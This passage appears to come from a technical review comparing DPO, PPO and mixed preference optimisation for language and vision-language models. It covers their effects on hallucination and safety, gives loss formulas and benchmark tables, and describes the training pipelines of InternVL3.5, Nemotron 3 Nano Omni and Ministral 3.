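PPO's objective distinguishes the good outcome from the bad one because its KL penalty covers all the answers the model gives. With the same $\beta$, the penalty is 0.06 for the good outcome and 0.60 for the bad one. The bad outcome would score higher on PPO's objective only if the reward model scored the bicycle answer about 0.6 higher than the correct one.

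DPO's loss does not rule out a model that favours answers outside the preference data, though training may avoid this outcome because it starts from the reference model and many other solutions have the same loss. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated some answers missing from its training data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting them.

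In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) place DPO and reinforcement learning algorithms in one mathematical framework. They argue that DPO does not optimise towards the distribution given in its original derivation. The original result holds if the preference pairs cover all possible answers, because they then determine the relative probability of every answer. Real datasets contain only a handful of answers per prompt, which leaves most of these probabilities undetermined.

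### Does PPO's advantage on text carry over to images?

Xu and colleagues found large differences between DPO and PPO. They trained Llama-2-7B, a text model, on answers with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Before preference training, 41.6% of its answers were safe. DPO raised this to 55.4%, or to 71.8% if the model first learned to imitate safe answers from the same dataset. PPO reached 99.5%. Four rounds of DPO on newly written answers reached 99.9%, but this required a learned reward model to label those answers, and the resulting model was much less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

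The result also depended on how well PPO was tuned. On beginner-level programming problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning. The first version of PPO, which used batches of 64, lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model brought it to 44.4%. Repeated rounds of DPO gave 34.2%, so a comparison with only the first version of PPO would have favoured DPO.

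Batch size may have affected PPO's results in the LLaVA-1.6 study, where Amirloo and colleagues used batches of only 32. Sun and colleagues used 512 answers per step for LLaVA-RLHF. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, however, PPO with small batches scored 0.706, almost as high as the fully tuned version's 0.718 and better than DPO's 0.611. Describing a photograph is probably more like dialogue than like programming, so the small batches may have hurt PPO's results only slightly.

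The mathematical argument also applies to images, because an image is part of the prompt. Multimodal DPO shows signs of the same weakness. In the mDPO experiments, the probability of the chosen answer often fell during training, so other answers must have become more likely. In the OPA-DPO experiments, fine-tuning the model on corrected answers beforehand made DPO much more effective, just as imitating safe answers had done for text.

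The advantage of PPO is less certain to carry over. The KL penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but many visual hallucinations are likely under it because of its language prior. If the reference model in the example had given the invented bicycle a probability of 10%, and the other two answers 45% each, the penalty for the bad outcome would have been 0.18 instead of 0.60. PPO would then prefer the bicycle answer if the reward model overrated it by about 0.16.

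PPO on images depends heavily on a reward model that can recognise what is in the picture. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, test cases provided an almost perfect reward. The best reward model that Amirloo and colleagues trained agreed with only 53% of the human corrections in RLHF-V. This difference in reward quality could explain why PPO had a clear lead over DPO on text but no lead in the LLaVA-1.6 study.

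### Comparisons on safety and social bias

The most closely matched comparison of DPO and PPO on images concerns harmful requests rather than hallucination. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately with each algorithm on the same preference dataset. In both cases they trained the projector and the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged.

The dataset has 93,258 training examples, with answers from 12 models. GPT-4V chose the better of two answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair once in each order. A separate safety classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe. Some pairs therefore teach the model to prefer an unsafe answer. The chosen answers are also about a fifth longer than the rejected ones. Both problems affect DPO directly and PPO through its reward model.

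Zhang and colleagues report that preference training made LLaVA safer both with and without a reward model. They also found both trained versions safer than the other open models they tested. In one example, when asked for a degrading and ageist way to mark a 28th birthday, the original model suggested a card, while both trained versions refused.

SPA-VL also covers social bias, with 10,684 training questions in a category called "unfair". But its main safety test has 265 questions, five for each of 53 narrow categories, which is far too few to show whether DPO or PPO reduces a particular stereotype more. A model that refuses to write something ageist may also still describe older and younger people differently when nobody asks for an insult.

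Another limitation is that many of SPA-VL's harmful requests are clear from the text alone. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B the SPA-VL questions with and without their images. The model gave unsafe answers 10.8% of the time with the images and 4.0% without them, a difference of 6.8 points. On their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, the difference was 24 points. A method could therefore do well on SPA-VL by learning to recognise harmful wording.

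Ji and colleagues also developed a reinforcement learning method that keeps helpfulness and safety apart. Each pair has one label for the more helpful answer and another for the safer one. Training then tries to raise a helpfulness reward $r$ while keeping a harm cost $c$ below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows when the average cost exceeds the limit, so harm counts for more until the model becomes safer. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and training can give more weight to helpfulness. Ordinary DPO uses one label per pair and cannot adjust this balance as it trains. If the safer answer is a bare refusal and the more helpful one is harmful, someone has to decide before training which to label as chosen.

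Ji and colleagues report that their method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Even if it outperformed ordinary DPO, that would not by itself show that reinforcement learning helped, because the method also uses twice as many labels per pair. The researchers also report that training was highly unstable and that, when performance stalled, they often couldn't tell whether the preference data, the settings or the method itself was the cause.

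## What do developers of current multimodal models use?

Some recent open models were trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, describe a family of models with 1 to 241 billion parameters that had preference training first and then reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model that also takes video and sound, and was trained in the same order but with more stages. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models from Mistral AI trained with a form of DPO that uses a reward model.

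| Model | Stages after supervised fine-tuning, in order | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-MPO | Mixed preference optimisation (MPO) | Preference pairs made from the developers' own models' answers |
| InternVL3.5 | MPO, then reinforcement learning | Pairs of the same kind, then rewards for new answers |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Online DPO | A reward model's ranking of two new answers |
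| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | MPO, then reinforcement learning on text, on images, on all kinds of input together, and on text again | Labels for correct and incorrect answers, then mostly rules, with some human-preference rewards for text |

Ministral's online DPO uses a "text-based" reward model to rank answers during training, so it doesn't remove the need for a separate reward model. The developers found that this method matched human preferences much better than supervised fine-tuning alone or DPO on fixed pairs. It also helped reduce answers that never end. If "text-based" means that the reward model doesn't receive the image, it can favour more helpful answers but can't check them against the image.

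### The three losses of mixed preference optimisation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed MPO after plain DPO had damaged their model's answers. After DPO training, 16.4% of InternVL2-8B's answers were so garbled or repetitive that a program couldn't find a final answer in them. They attribute this to a fall in the probability of the chosen answers, a problem that mDPO's anchor also addresses.

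MPO adds two losses to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}}$$

The quality loss judges each answer separately. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_l)$$

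where $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. The first half has the same form as mDPO's anchor. The second half stops a rejected answer from keeping a high reward just because the chosen answer's reward is higher still. With $\delta=0$, rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 give a quality loss of 1.35, while rewards of 0.15 and −0.15 give 1.24. The DPO loss is the same for both pairs, because the gap is 0.3 each time.

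The quality loss gives little protection against a general fall in probability, because $\delta$ falls along with the rewards. That is the job of the generation loss, which is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, applied to the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. This loss falls only if the chosen answer becomes more likely in absolute terms. For an answer of 300 tokens, the average for chosen answers in the reasoning data, its gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.003, compared with 0.04 for the weighted DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but the gradient of the generation loss doesn't.

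Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the losses on M3CoT, a set of questions that require reasoning about images. The table gives InternVL2-8B's percentage accuracy when it answered directly and when it first reasoned step by step.

| Training | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4 | 78.9 |
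| DPO and quality loss | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

After plain DPO, the model did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly. Adding either loss fixed this, and adding both brought almost no further gain. The generation loss also cut the share of unreadable answers to 0.4%, compared with 0.3% for the full method. These results strongly support adding one of the losses but give little reason to use both.

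Later developers have treated the generation loss as optional. NVIDIA's description of MPO includes only the DPO and quality losses. In their work on checklists for reward models, Yu, Hong and colleagues found that adding a generation loss to DPO made Qwen3-VL worse at most tasks, though it helped with counting, where the model tended to state the number before counting.

### Pairs from right and wrong reasoning

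Most of the pairs for MPO need no judge. Suppose the car park photograph comes with the question "How many suitcases are there?" and the known answer is three. The model writes up to 32 solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Solutions that end in "three" can become chosen answers and the others rejected ones, with up to 15 pairs per question. A solution without a clear final answer counts as wrong, so the model also learns to follow the required format.

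Wang, Chen and colleagues made about 2.5 million pairs this way. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that counts a handbag as a suitcase and misses a real suitcase can still reach the right total and become a chosen answer. The researchers left out general image questions whose reference answer is a single word or phrase, because the program could mark a synonym or a full sentence as wrong.

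For questions without a checkable answer, they made another 750,000 pairs with a method called DropoutNTP. The chosen answer is the model's complete answer. To produce the rejected answer, the model continues from the first half of the chosen one without the image. BDHS makes its rejected answers in a similar way.

To test DropoutNTP on hallucination, the researchers took the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V and changed only the rejected answers. All results are percentages of answers that contain a hallucination.

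| Rejected answers | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4 | 40.6 |
| POVID's method | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| RLAIF-V's method | 7.3 | 32.3 |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6 | 31.3 |

DropoutNTP did about as well as RLAIF-V, which has another model check each claim, and used 571 tokens per pair instead of 993. Their results on MMHal-Bench differed by a single answer. The cut-off point mattered more: on Object HalBench, the hallucination rate was 9.3% when the model kept only the first quarter of the answer and 11.6% when it kept three quarters. If the opening is short, the rejected answer may be too obviously bad, and if it is long, the two answers may hardly differ. The comparison doesn't include coverage, so some of the improvement may come from less complete descriptions.

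Training on the full mixture of data gave smaller gains. InternVL2-8B's POPE score rose from 86.9 to 87.0 with direct answers and from 82.9 to 88.1 with step-by-step reasoning, so its best score rose by 1.2 points. MPO therefore seems to have stopped reasoning from harming the model's answers about objects, without making the model much better at recognising them. On MMHal-Bench, the rating rose from 3.3 to 3.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.8 to 4.2 for the 76-billion one.

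The developers then applied MPO to all seven sizes of InternVL2.5, from 1 to 78 billion parameters. According to InternVL's user guide, *Mixed Preference Optimization*, training used only about 400,000 of the roughly 3 million pairs. The developers withheld instructions that came from users of the public demo to protect their privacy. Without them, according to the guide, anyone repeating the training may get lower scores on MMHal-Bench and two tests of general helpfulness.

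### Before reinforcement learning, after it or not at all

Wang, Gao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5 with MPO on about 200,000 pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 70,000 questions. The second stage used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole answers rather than single tokens. Using the 8-billion-parameter model, they compared this sequence with each stage alone by average score on seven tests of reasoning and mathematics.

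| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieved almost three quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO with about a twentieth of the compute time. It needed so little partly because the preference pairs already existed, and the 300 hours may not include the time taken to generate them. Reinforcement learning added 4.0 points after MPO and 3.7 without it, so the two gains were nearly additive. This is good evidence for using MPO and reinforcement learning together, but not for using plain DPO, because MPO includes two other losses.

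The researchers also say that running MPO first makes training more stable. The pairs are fixed, so the model can't exploit a faulty reward by writing new answers. They also observed that stronger models then behave more steadily during reinforcement learning. The second stage raised the average score at all eight model sizes they tested, but scores on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, fell at five of them.

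A developer might run DPO last if reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards, because preference pairs can also cover tone, usefulness and open-ended descriptions. However, pairs from another model could also change the style or reasoning that reinforcement learning has just improved.

Saving compute is a poor reason to leave out DPO if reinforcement learning follows, since skipping MPO in the InternVL3.5 experiment would have saved only about 5% of the GPU hours. Unsuitable preference pairs are a better reason. Leaving out reinforcement learning saves far more compute, and may be sensible if the budget is small or few of the intended tasks have checkable answers.

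NVIDIA's image stage used rules to score many kinds of task. Its prompts, about 74,000 in total, included charts, mathematics, puzzles and places to click on a screen. Programs compared text with known answers, checked whether formulas were equivalent, or measured how far a click was from its target. The developers also included some questions that couldn't be answered from the image, to train the model to abstain. These made up about 4,000 of the 120,000 prompts in the later stage that mixed all kinds of input.

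Prompts with a false premise target hallucination directly. If the question is "What breed is the dog?" and the photograph shows no dog, the model should say so, and a program can reward that answer without a reward model. This trains the model to reject false premises, but it doesn't check every object in an open-ended description.

### Pairs from written criteria

Yu, Hong and colleagues, at Huawei, also used their checklists to make preference pairs in their rDPO method. Each checklist has essential criteria, which cover what the user needs, and additional criteria, which cover helpful details. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. The model being trained writes 32 answers, and a judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The judge does this three times, and the method uses the median.

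The table applies the method to an invented checklist for the car park photograph. The total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

| Answer | People load luggage into a car (essential, 3) | Underground car park (essential, 3) | Suitcase and backpack (additional, 2) | Black car (additional, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people load a suitcase into a black car in an underground car park. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
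| The same sentence, with a dog on the back seat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| A black car stands outside a hotel. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A chosen answer must meet nearly all the essential criteria, a rejected one must clearly fall short on them, and their totals must differ by at least 5. The first and third answers therefore make a pair, but the first and second don't, because this checklist has no criterion about the dog. A checklist of what an answer should contain is better for detecting omissions than invented details, unless its writers anticipate those details.

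The experiments compared rDPO with training on preference pairs based only on whether the final answer was correct. Both versions used new answers from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and the same training settings. AI2D tests diagram understanding, and ChartQA tests chart reading.

| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| DPO, pairs by correctness | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
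| DPO, pairs by checklist | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 |

Training on pairs chosen by correctness lowered all three scores, whereas in the MPO experiments it had raised InternVL2-8B's M3CoT score by about 20 points. One difference is that Qwen3-VL started far higher, so it had less to gain from learning which final answers were right. Another is that Yu, Hong and colleagues used plain DPO, which had also caused problems for InternVL2. They didn't test correctness pairs with the full MPO loss in this comparison, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

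On a broader internal benchmark, rDPO scored 61.0, compared with 59.5 for the original model and 52.4 for that model when instructed to be concise. The paper emphasises the lead of almost 9 points over the concise version, but the gain over the original model was only 1.5 points. Removing the special role of essential criteria lowered the score to 58.4, below the original model's, so the gain depended on the rules for selecting pairs. None of these tests measures hallucination separately.

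The checklist affects training only through the choice of pairs, because the DPO loss receives two answers and a label but not the criterion on which the rejected answer failed. Yu, Hong and colleagues suggest using the scores directly as rewards in GRPO, which would make the judge and its checklist a reward model inside the training loop.

### What training reports show about hallucination

Technical reports describe which training stages developers chose, but seldom how each stage affected hallucination. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested InternVL3.5 after every stage only on reasoning and mathematics. For hallucination, they compared the finished models with the previous generation, InternVL3. POPE scores fell at all five model sizes that exist in both generations, while HallusionBench scores rose at three of the five. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the POPE score fell from 91.1 to 88.7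 and the HallusionBench score rose from 49.9 to 54.5.

The researchers suspect that their focus on text and reasoning slightly harmed general image understanding. But the two generations also differ in their language models and training data, so it isn't clear from the comparison whether MPO, reinforcement learning or something else caused the changes. Greater caution could also explain part of the fall on POPE, because some cautious answers are marked wrong due to errors in the benchmark's labels.

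The image tests for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni include no dedicated hallucination benchmark, so they don't show whether the unanswerable questions reduced hallucination. Developers of the leading closed models disclose even less. They rarely publish their training data, the order of their training stages or the results after each stage, so outsiders can't tell how much DPO contributed to those models.
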